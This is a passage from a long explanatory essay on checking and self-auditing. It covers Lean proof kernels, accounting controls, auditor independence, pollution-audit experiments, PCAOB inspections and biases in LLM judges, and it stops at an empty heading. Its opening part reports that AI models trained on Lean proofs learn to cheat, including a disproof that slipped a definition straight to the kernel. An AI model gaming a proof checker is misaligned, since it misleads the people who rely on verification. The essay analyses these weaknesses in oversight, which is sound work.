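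The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if the set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. Like the proofs about HOL Light, this one assumes something stronger than the logic it is about. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so that kernel remains in the trusted base.

A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still keep the program from running as written. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to occur in the Rust compiler too, so a proof that passes both kernels is well protected against compiler bugs. This is similar to Wheeler's use of a second compiler. Since both kernels use the same checking procedure, their agreement is little evidence that the procedure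 is right, so the consistency proof has to establish that.

Running another kernel can be fast. Con-leche can check the whole Mathlib library in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. But projects are growing quickly. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem has over 13 million, and another project has over 50 million. De Moura says the present method of passing proofs to external kernels does not scale to libraries this large.

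### A bet on what will get through

Two researchers, Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on whether someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that temporarily fools experts. Under the terms they give in *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the proof has to appear within a year, pass comparator, and get the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, who must take at least 48 hours to find the flaw.

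Max expects this to happen. AI companies have a strong incentive to train models on Lean proofs, because a computer can grade them automatically, and models trained this way tend to learn to cheat. He thinks it's unclear whether OpenAI's models found all of their Lean bugs because someone asked them to look, or found some while trying to get a proof accepted.

Thomas, who writes programs that inspect and extend Lean, also expects more bugs and more cheating. He is betting that people will notice quickly, because they can examine a suspicious proof in many ways that the kernel doesn't. For example, the central definition in the Collatz disproof went directly to the kernel. If someone rewrites it as ordinary Lean source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could also tell that it was cheating. These checks test different things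 from a kernel, so by Littlewood and Miller's argument they may add more than another kernel would.

But Thomas worries about the size of proofs. Experts can audit a short proof by hand, whereas an AI model can easily produce 100 million lines with a trick hidden among them. He also concedes that his case has little bearing on valid proofs of the wrong statement, which every kernel should accept.

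## What happens when the audited party controls the audit?

A second proof kernel may share the first one's bugs, but it has no conflict of interest. People who check payments and accounts can take bribes, fear losing a client, or want to protect their own earlier work. Accountants try to prevent these conflicts with rules about who does which job and who pays whom.

### Four people for one payment

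Suppose the firm with the ledger program buys printers for $12,000. The payment has four steps, and a different person carries out each one:

1. The office manager requests the payment and attaches the supplier's invoice.
2. The finance manager confirms that the printers arrived and approves the request.
3. The cashier pays the supplier, but only after seeing the approval.
4. The bookkeeper records the payment and compares the ledger with the bank statement.

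If one person submitted invoices, approved them, paid them and kept the ledger, she could invent a supplier, send its payments to her own account and record them as printer purchases. The ledger would still balance. When different people do these jobs, an office manager who submits a false invoice has to get it past the finance manager. A cashier who pays herself leaves a withdrawal on the bank statement that matches no approved request. The bookkeeper can falsify the ledger but can't move any money.

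This arrangement is called *separation of duties*, a rule that no person may both carry out and approve the same transaction. The firm's rule requiring two approvals for large payments lacks this safeguard, since one clerk can give both.

### Rules that a computer can enforce

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned these office practices into a model for computer systems. Military computer security was then mostly about who could read secret files. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about who can change their data. For a ledger, their rules amount to the following:

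- Staff can change the ledger only by running approved programs, such as "request payment" and "approve payment".
- Someone certifies that each program turns a valid ledger into another valid ledger. The payment program, for example, must always enter a debit and an equal credit.
- The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and someone certifies that the list separates duties.
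- The system confirms each user's identity.
- Every program writes to a log that it can add to but not alter, with enough detail for someone to reconstruct what happened.
- A program that takes typed input must handle anything a user might type, or reject it.
- Whoever certifies a program may not run it.

The rules support an argument by induction. If the ledger is valid at the start, and every permitted program keeps it valid, it stays valid. A separate procedure checks the starting state, for example by comparing the ledger with a count of the stock. The last rule applies separation of duties to the system itself. Without it, a programmer could certify a payment program with a flaw that only he knew about, and then exploit it.

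The computer can enforce only some of these rules. It can stop the cashier from running "approve payment", but it can't determine whether the list of permissions is sensible, so the people who certify both the list and the programs are part of the trusted base.

A fixed list can also be too rigid. In a small office, two managers may both request and approve payments as long as neither approves their own, so whether a manager may approve a payment depends on who requested it. Nash and Poland call this kind of policy dynamic separation of duty. They also examine a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions. It failed Clark and Wilson's rules even though it had a sensible policy that included separation of duties, so a system can break the rules and still be well protected.

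None of these rules stops two people who agree to cheat. If the office manager and the finance manager split the proceeds of a false invoice, the system records a request from one authorised user and an approval from another, just as it would for a real purchase. One person who knows a colleague's password can produce the same record.

Clark and Wilson acknowledged this weakness and suggested choosing at random who performs each step. Suppose ten clerks can approve each other's requests, and two of them are colluding. If one submits a false invoice and the system picks the approver at random from the other nine, there is a one-in-nine chance that the invoice goes to the accomplice rather than an honest clerk.

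Separation of duties is also weak against the person who hired all four employees and can dismiss them. A managing director who tells the finance manager to approve an invoice will often get the approval. Shareholders and lenders therefore want someone outside the firm to examine the accounts.

### Auditing one's own work

An outside auditor may still have a reason to approve bad accounts. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes a code that sorts such reasons into five types of threat. IESBA (2025) defines one of them, the *self-review threat*, as the risk that an accountant will not properly evaluate their own earlier work, or that of a colleague at the same firm, when the current job relies on it.

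The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets similar standards for audits of government bodies and programs. GAO's *Independence* gives examples of threats to an auditor's independence, such as an audit organisation reporting on how well a financial system works after designing it, or auditing records based on original data it prepared. Using a different office of the same organisation doesn't remove the threat, because GAO treats all the offices as one auditor.

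Self-review can go wrong even if the auditor is honest. An accountant who misunderstood a tax rule when she prepared the accounts will probably misunderstand it again when she audits them, just as the ledger program repeats its faulty comparison when it checks its own log. Embarrassment can also affect her judgment. GAO lists discovering a significant error in one's own earlier work as a *self-interest threat*, meaning that a financial or other interest may influence an auditor's judgment.

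The most common self-interest threat is that the client pays the auditor. IESBA acknowledges that this always creates a threat when the client also negotiates the fee, but notes that users of financial statements generally accept the practice. Its code bans audit fees that depend on the result. To limit a firm's dependence on one client, the code also normally requires the firm to give up the audit if a listed company or similar client provides more than 15% of its total fees for five years in a row.

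The two threats can occur separately. A government auditor whose salary doesn't depend on the result still has a self-review threat if he designed the system he is auditing. A newly hired private auditor who has never worked for the client has no work of her own to review, but she may want the client to hire her again. Having somebody else do the audit deals with the self-review threat, but not with the financial threat if the client also chooses and pays the replacement.

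For listed companies and similar clients, IESBA forbids audit firms from providing internal audit services that might create a self-review threat. For other clients, it suggests that having staff from outside the audit team do the work might be enough to address the threat. It has no comparable ban on clients paying their auditors.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Economists studied this question in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court order had required plants with high pollution potential since 1996 to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the plant's air and water.

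The system had formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But auditors and people at the plants said in interviews that plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that reported a payment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

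Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that needed an audit from a private firm. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240, the control group, under the old one. The new system had four parts:

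1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these *backchecks* but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

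Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of control plants. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what an independent team found at the same plants, under both systems:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

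The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors tended to invent figures just inside the limit. For fine particles from boilers, they reported 73% of the control plants as emitting between 75% and 100% of the limit. The backchecks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

If we assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as too high, these figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly a report of compliance indicated actual compliance. Under the old system, 44.3% of readings were actually above the limit, and auditors passed 28.8 of those 44.3 percentage points, or 65%. A report of compliance therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Under the new system, auditors passed 5.4 of 38.5 percentage points, or 14%, which gives a ratio of about 7.

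A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at control plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

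With accurate audits, the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. Closure notices and orders to cut off utilities made up less than 10% of its responses to plants that exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70% of its responses to plants at more than ten times the limit.

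Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does.

### What the experiment could not separate

The plants in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central fund, the backchecks or the bonuses. The sample was too small to test each part separately. The researchers also expected some parts to fail if used alone. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, whoever paid the fee. An auditor with a higher fee and no backchecks could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

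Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so the increase wasn't simply due to more honest firms joining the new system. Extra income can't explain it either, since a firm could have spent the money on better audits under both systems.

When the bonuses began in the second year, the pollution auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests the bonuses had an effect of their own. But the researchers didn't assign the bonuses at random, and something else might have changed at the same time.

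The plants also kept some control under both systems. They knew the date of an audit in advance and could run their cleaning equipment that day. About 30% of plants submitted no report in a given year, and there were signs that under the old system the dirtiest plants were the ones not reporting.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials a say in who audits a plant. In August 2025 India's government issued national rules that also assign environmental auditors at random, but a government officer's report overrides the auditor's if they conflict. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the legal blog Law and Other Things, objects that this reduces the audits to advice. It adds that an official's report does not remove the suspicion of bias when the polluter is a government company.

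### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Gujarat's auditors mainly had a financial conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the American energy company Enron, had both kinds. In the 1990s it also took over much of Enron's internal audit work. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

Enron used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Andersen advised on how to account for some of these deals, then audited the results. A committee of Enron's board reported in 2002 that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these partnerships. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from Enron matters in early 2001.

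In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. In 2002 a jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury incorrect instructions, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its clients and staff.

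Enron is a clear example of an auditor with mixed roles, but weak evidence about which role did the damage. Andersen might have approved the partnerships to protect its fees, to defend its own advice, or because its accountants had misjudged them. Enron cannot be compared with an otherwise identical company that had a different auditor, so the Gujarat experiment, which had a comparison group, is more informative.

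Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which bars auditors of listed companies from providing many other services to the same client, including bookkeeping, designing financial systems and internal audit. The Act also makes independent directors, instead of executives, responsible for hiring the auditor, and it created a board to inspect audit firms.

These changes addressed self-review more than fees, since the company still pays its auditor. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In every market the economists knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

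### Management's report and the auditor's

Sarbanes–Oxley also made it possible to compare self-assessment with an outside check. Each year, management must report on whether the company's *internal controls* work. These are procedures, such as separation of duties, meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. At larger companies, the outside auditor must give a separate opinion on the same controls.

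Comparing who found the faults within the same companies is better than counting the weaknesses in published reports. The count would be misleading because small companies, which often have only management's report, admit to weaknesses more often than large ones, partly because they have too few employees to separate duties properly.

*Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (2011), by Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham, uses data from audit firms to compare how companies and their auditors find and rate faults in the companies' internal controls. Auditors had found about three-quarters of the faults that remained at the end of the year, and companies tended to rate faults as less serious than the auditors did. The count leaves out faults that management found and repaired during the year, so insiders probably found a larger share than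 it suggests.

Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) studied small companies that didn't need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that the companies lost $719 million in earnings because they failed to fix weaknesses in their controls. They also estimated that share prices were slow to reflect $935 million in lost value at companies that had wrongly reported effective controls. The exemption wasn't assigned at random, so these estimates depend on how well the researchers accounted for other differences between companies.

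An outside opinion is no guarantee either. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had disclosed the weaknesses while the accounts were wrong.

### The case for self-assessment

Insiders usually know more than auditors. An auditor in Gujarat was supposed to spend about three days a year at each plant, while the plant's engineers were there all year. A company's bookkeeper may know which manager always wants payments approved in a hurry, and an auditor who samples 500 invoices may never find out. Insiders can also repair a fault the day they notice it.

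Outside checks are expensive and may add little. William Kinney and Marcy Shepardson (2011) compared small companies that had to get an auditor's opinion on their controls with others that had to supply only management's report. They concluded that management's report, together with an ordinary audit of the accounts, might reveal weaknesses at a lower cost. This is less favourable to outside opinions than the estimates by Ge and her colleagues, perhaps partly because Kinney and Shepardson looked at how many weaknesses companies disclosed, while the later study also tried to estimate how many they hid. In both studies, an outside auditor still examined the accounts.

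Some rules meant to make auditors more independent may do harm. Compulsory rotation, which forces a company to change auditors every few years, prevents cosy relationships but also discards what the old auditor had learned. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in an audit firm's first three years with a client than in later years. That may be because new auditors miss more, or because companies planning fraud tend to change auditors.

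Keeping the audit firm but changing the partner in charge may work better. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) found that under compulsory partner rotation in China, auditors required more corrections to the accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A departing partner has a reason to be careful, knowing that a colleague will soon read the files.

Before the experiment, Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same plant, yet more than a quarter of their readings still falsely reported compliance. Plants had to change auditors, but they still chose and paid the new ones. For financial audits, where it takes time to learn a client's books, Duflo and colleagues suggest that an outside body might assign each auditor for several years at a time.

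When managers assess their own controls, a bad result is stronger evidence than a good one, as with the ledger program's check of itself. Managers have little to gain from inventing a weakness, so investors can usually believe them when they report one.

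## Who checks the auditor?

In the Gujarat experiment, engineering colleges repeated a sample of the auditors' readings to see whether the auditors were telling the truth. A suspicious plant owner could ask who checked the colleges, and who checked those checkers. If every checker needs a checker, the chain goes on forever, loops back to someone already in it, or stops at something that nobody checks. Ancient Greek sceptics used the same three options to attack claims to knowledge. A real audit chain has to loop or stop, because nobody can hire endless auditors.

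From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder kept near Paris, and the chain of checks on weights ended there. An inspector tested a shop's scales with a set of weights, a laboratory compared those weights with the national standard, and the national laboratory occasionally compared its standard with the cylinder. The cylinder could not be wrong, because its mass was one kilogram by definition. By about 1990, most of its official copies had become roughly 50 micrograms heavier relative to it, but comparing them could not show whether the copies had gained mass or the cylinder had lost it.

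American financial oversight forms a partial loop. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the PCAOB, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the SEC's financial statements, and a private accounting firm audits GAO's. The loop is only partial because each body checks something different. GAO's audit can show that the SEC recorded its spending correctly, but not that it supervises the PCAOB well.

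### When another layer is worth paying for

If checkers make only honest mistakes, a firm doesn't need an endless chain of them. Suppose faults in a ledger would cost the firm $100,000 a year, and a check catches 80% of them, which saves $80,000. A second check that catches 80% of the remaining faults saves $16,000, and a third saves $3,200. If each check costs $10,000, the firm should buy two and accept the remaining risk. This assumes that each checker can find faults the others missed. If the second checker applies the same bad rule as the first, it will miss the same faults and save nothing.

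Some layers work mainly by making the layer below more careful. An inspector who looks at one audit in ten and recognises 80% of the bad ones will find only 8% of all bad audits. If a purely selfish auditor can save $10,000 by skimping on an audit, an 8% chance of getting caught will deter them only if the penalty is more than $125,000.

A dishonest checker is harder to deal with, because whoever checks that checker might be dishonest too. The economist David Rahman showed in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) how an employer can sometimes avoid hiring anyone else. The employer occasionally tells a worker, in secret, to do the job badly, and pays the monitor only if the monitor's report matches the instruction. For example, a director could plant a false invoice and reward the bookkeeper for finding it. The director already knows the answer, so nobody else has to check the bookkeeper's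 report, but the scheme still depends on the director wanting the truth.

Regulators sometimes decide that a layer of oversight costs too much. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule that would require audit firms with more than 100 listed clients to give outsiders a role in overseeing their quality control. In June 2026, before the rule took effect, the Board proposed dropping this requirement. The Board had concluded that the role was harder and more expensive to set up than it had expected, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026).

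### From peer review to inspection

Before 2002, American audit firms reviewed one another. Under a program that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants started in 1977, a firm with listed clients had another firm examine its quality control every three years. A Public Oversight Board, funded by the profession, oversaw the program. In 2000, when the board planned special reviews of whether the large firms were following independence rules, the profession's representatives told the board they would not pay for the reviews.

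No major firm ever failed a peer review. In the winter of 2001–02, within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte gave a clean report on the quality controls of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. The reviews did provide some useful information, at least about smaller firms, which made up most of the peer review program's members. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox (2005) found that audit firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a critical one, so clients evidently found the reviews informative.

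Sarbanes–Oxley replaced peer review of these audits with inspections by the PCAOB, whose inspectors don't work for competing firms. The Board inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least once every three years. If a firm fixes weaknesses in its quality control within a year, the Board keeps its criticisms of them secret. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found that clients had responded to peer reviews but did not respond in the same way to the Board's reports.

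Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) estimated how inspections affect audits. The Board has authority over the auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States, but for years China and several European countries refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux compared auditors whom the Board could inspect with auditors in countries that kept it out. The two groups had been similar before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive the coming year and reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

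Governments decided which auditors the Board could inspect, so the two groups were not chosen at random. But the groups were similar beforehand, which makes it unlikely that the inspected auditors were simply better to begin with. The comparison is between auditors the Board could inspect and those it could not, so some of the effect may come from the prospect of an inspection. An auditor who fears an inspector might also issue more warnings just to be safe.

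### What the Board's figures mean

In 2025 the Board's staff examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. They found a serious deficiency in 23% of them, as Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*:

| Audit firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four in the US | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
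| US firms outside the networks, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in the networks | 24% | 26% |
| Foreign firms outside the networks | 76% | 58% |

A deficiency here means the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence. The accounts may still be right, just as the printers may have arrived even if the finance manager approved the invoice without looking. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from an industry body, points out that of 312 audits the Board reviewed in 2025, only one led a company to correct its accounts.

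The rates also do not apply to audits in general. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* explains that inspectors choose audits largely by risk and only some at random. Suppose, for example, that a tenth of all audits are risky, that half of the risky ones are deficient, and that 5% of the others are. The true rate is then 9.5%. If inspectors take 40% of their sample from the risky group, they will report 23%. If they take only 20% from that group the next year, they will report 14%, even though no auditor has improved.

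The fall in 2025 was large enough to make some people suspicious. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that random variation would produce a drop like the Big Four's about once in 14,000 times. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then 5%. The Big Four's combined rate was 8%, but would have been between 14% and 17% if their earlier trend had continued.

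The post suggests that the inspector may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the Board's members and cut its budget. A firm can dispute draft findings in private before the Board publishes them, then ask the SEC to review them. The previous year, the Board dated all four firms' reports the same day, but this time the dates were spread over nine weeks, which might mean that some firms had challenged their findings. The post describes this as speculation. The smaller US firms' rates also fell sharply, which is hard to explain by favours to the four largest. A general improvement, a more lenient standard or a different choice of audits would each fit the figures better. A separate team could help settle the question by reinspecting a random sample of audits from both years without seeing the original findings.

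Christina Ho, a former member of the Board, makes nearly the opposite complaint. According to Gibson Dunn's summary, she argues that inspectors pay too much attention to paperwork, and cites as evidence that deficiency rates rose while corrections to published accounts became much rarer. But a company corrects its accounts only after somebody notices an error, so corrections would also become rarer if auditors noticed fewer errors.

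Inspections also work only if firms can't predict them. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, including that staff had used leaked lists of the audits the Board planned to inspect to improve the files beforehand. The Board's current chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to find risky audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Firms know their own weaknesses, so this could make inspections more efficient. But a firm that rated its worst audits as safe would steer inspectors away from them, so the Board would still need to choose some audits at random.

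### Who controls the Board?

The Board is still operating, though some members of Congress want to abolish it. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to reorganise the SEC (Ripon Advance, *Kim's REG Act advanced by committee*, 2026). The bill would close the Board two years after becoming law and move its work to a new office inside the SEC (Office of Rep. Wagner, *SEC Reform and Restructuring Act Section by Section*). A similar attempt failed in the Senate in 2025.

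The Board also faces a lawsuit from an accountant who argues that its funding, appointments and disciplinary system are unconstitutional. The Justice Department has asked the court to rule for the Board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid* (2025). King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports that an appeals court ruled in June 2026 that the accountant could not remain anonymous. That ruling did not decide whether the Board is constitutional. In November the Board approved a plan to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026).

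The SEC can replace the Board's members and approves its budget, so the Board is independent of the audit firms only as long as the SEC wants it to be.

### Reviewers who review each other

Many large organisations have an internal audit department, which examines the organisation's controls and usually reports to its board of directors. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires these departments to get an outside assessment at least once every five years. A department may assess itself if an independent outsider then validates the result. Under the institute's guidance, two departments that assess each other are not independent, but three or more that assess one another in a circle may be.

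Accreditation bodies check one another in a larger circle. A factory may need a certificate from a testing laboratory, and an accreditation body decides whether the laboratory is competent. Under European Union law, each member country has a single national accreditation body, which must submit to evaluation by its peers. The evaluators visit the body's offices and watch its staff assess a laboratory.

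A circle of three prevents the most obvious kind of bargain. If A fails B, B can't retaliate by failing A, because B reviews C. But all three may still want to avoid a scandal that would make customers doubt certificates in general, and in that case a larger circle doesn't help.

Mutual review isn't a self-check, because a visiting evaluator sees files and laboratories that could contradict the claims of the body under review. The strength of a pass as evidence depends on whether the reviewer would have reported a failure. Suppose a good body always passes, and an honest reviewer passes a bad one 10% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 10. If there is a 30% chance that the reviewers are trading favours and pass everyone, a bad body passes 37% of the time, and the ratio falls to 2.7.

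Mutual review also can't reveal a mistake that all the reviewers share, such as misreading a standard in the same way. That kind of mistake has to be exposed by an outside check. Laboratories get one from *proficiency tests*, in which an organiser sends many laboratories samples of the same material, such as water with a known amount of lead, and compares their results with the right answer. A laboratory that reports half the true amount fails, regardless of its accreditation body's opinion of it.

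### Where the checking stops

A chain of checks can safely end at evidence that anyone can recheck. In 2019 scientists redefined the kilogram using a constant of nature instead of the cylinder kept near Paris. Any laboratory with the right equipment can now measure a kilogram, so no one has to trust a single object.

Public evidence helps only if somebody acts on it. From 2000 onwards, Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, warned the SEC that Bernard Madoff's investment business was probably a fraud. One of his reasons was that Madoff's supposed strategy would have needed more options (contracts to buy or sell at a set price) than existed in the whole market. The SEC examined or investigated Madoff's business several times but never confirmed his trades with an independent source.

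Madoff's auditor, the small firm Friehling & Horowitz, told the accountants' institute for 15 years that it did no audits, so nobody reviewed its work. The PCAOB did not then inspect auditors of private brokerage firms. Congress gave it that power in 2010. The Board found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

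People inside a company can also provide a check that doesn't depend on another audit, because they may already know what happened. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where an employee who reports fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41%. A whistleblower can be mistaken or malicious, so someone still has to check the accusation, but investigators can use it to decide where to look.

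The risk of being sued gives auditors a reason to be careful even when no inspector is watching. In 2018 a federal judge ordered the audit firm PwC to pay $625 million for failing to detect a fraud connected with Colonial Bank, which collapsed in 2009. The parties later settled for $335 million. Judges make mistakes too, and appeals have to end somewhere. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the US Supreme Court in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final," meaning that no higher court could overturn its mistakes.

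Madoff's fraud ended in December 2008, when clients asked for about $7 billion and he couldn't pay, which no auditor's opinion could change. But insolvency usually comes too late to protect anyone, and a business that can pay its debts is not necessarily honest. Madoff had met withdrawals for years with other clients' money.

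## Can AI models and their developers check themselves?

AI developers do not yet have an equivalent of the inspectors who examine financial auditors. They mostly test their own models, and they increasingly use those models to do the testing. Researchers call a language model that grades answers a *judge*. It scores an answer or picks the better of two, far faster and more cheaply than a person could.

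### Do models favour their own answers?

In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared judge models with human judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4 favoured its own answers by about 10%, and an early version of Claude favoured its own by about 25%. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers thought they had too little data to be sure of any of these results.

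A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. To separate quality from bias, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores with *gold judgments*, which stand in for the answers' real quality. For example, a judge might give its own answers an average of 8.5 points and a rival's answers 7. If the gold judgments put the judge's own answers at 8, only half a point of that gap comes from the judge overrating its own answers.

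Hard questions can also make a judge seem to favor itself, because a model that got a question wrong is likely to misjudge other answers to it too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over a better one with how often it picks a similar model's wrong answer. If the figures are 60% and 50%, only 10 percentage points are self-preference, and the rest is poor judgment. With this comparison, only about half of the apparent cases of self-preference remained statistically significant.

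*Play Favorites* (Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) used expert human ratings to adjust for quality across more than 5,000 answers and nine AI judges. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still scored their own answers higher than the quality justified. They also overrated answers from other models from the same developer.

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, studied models' preference for their own answers using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, which have checkable answers. Stronger models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, because those answers were more often correct. But when a strong model was wrong, it was more likely than a weak one to prefer its own answer. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this problem.

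One precaution is to forbid models to grade themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does this, so it can measure whether judges favour other models from their own family. It cites earlier work in which judges did so even when they graded answers against a detailed list of requirements. In other experiments, judges favoured models that merely behaved like them, so choosing a judge from another company may not be enough to prevent favouritism.

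### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In one set of results, the rate was 60%. The rate was higher for models from the same developer or with the same basic design. It was also higher for more accurate models, even though the measure excludes questions that either model got right.

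*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but someone who didn't already know the law could not tell which one.

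Some of this agreement may not reflect a shared flaw in the models. If the answer key is wrong, every model that knows the law will appear to make the same mistake. Some wrong answers are also nearly right, so competent models will tend to choose them. But neither explanation makes the vote more useful to a client who needs the correct answer.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall in exact proportion. It was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be 53%.

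The study's range for the usual correlation among human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from earlier research. The comparison may exaggerate the difference between people and models, because some questions have surprising outcomes that make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. A fair test would give both groups the same questions.

All of this affects anyone who uses one model to check another, because the second model may miss the same errors as the first.

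### When a model corrects itself

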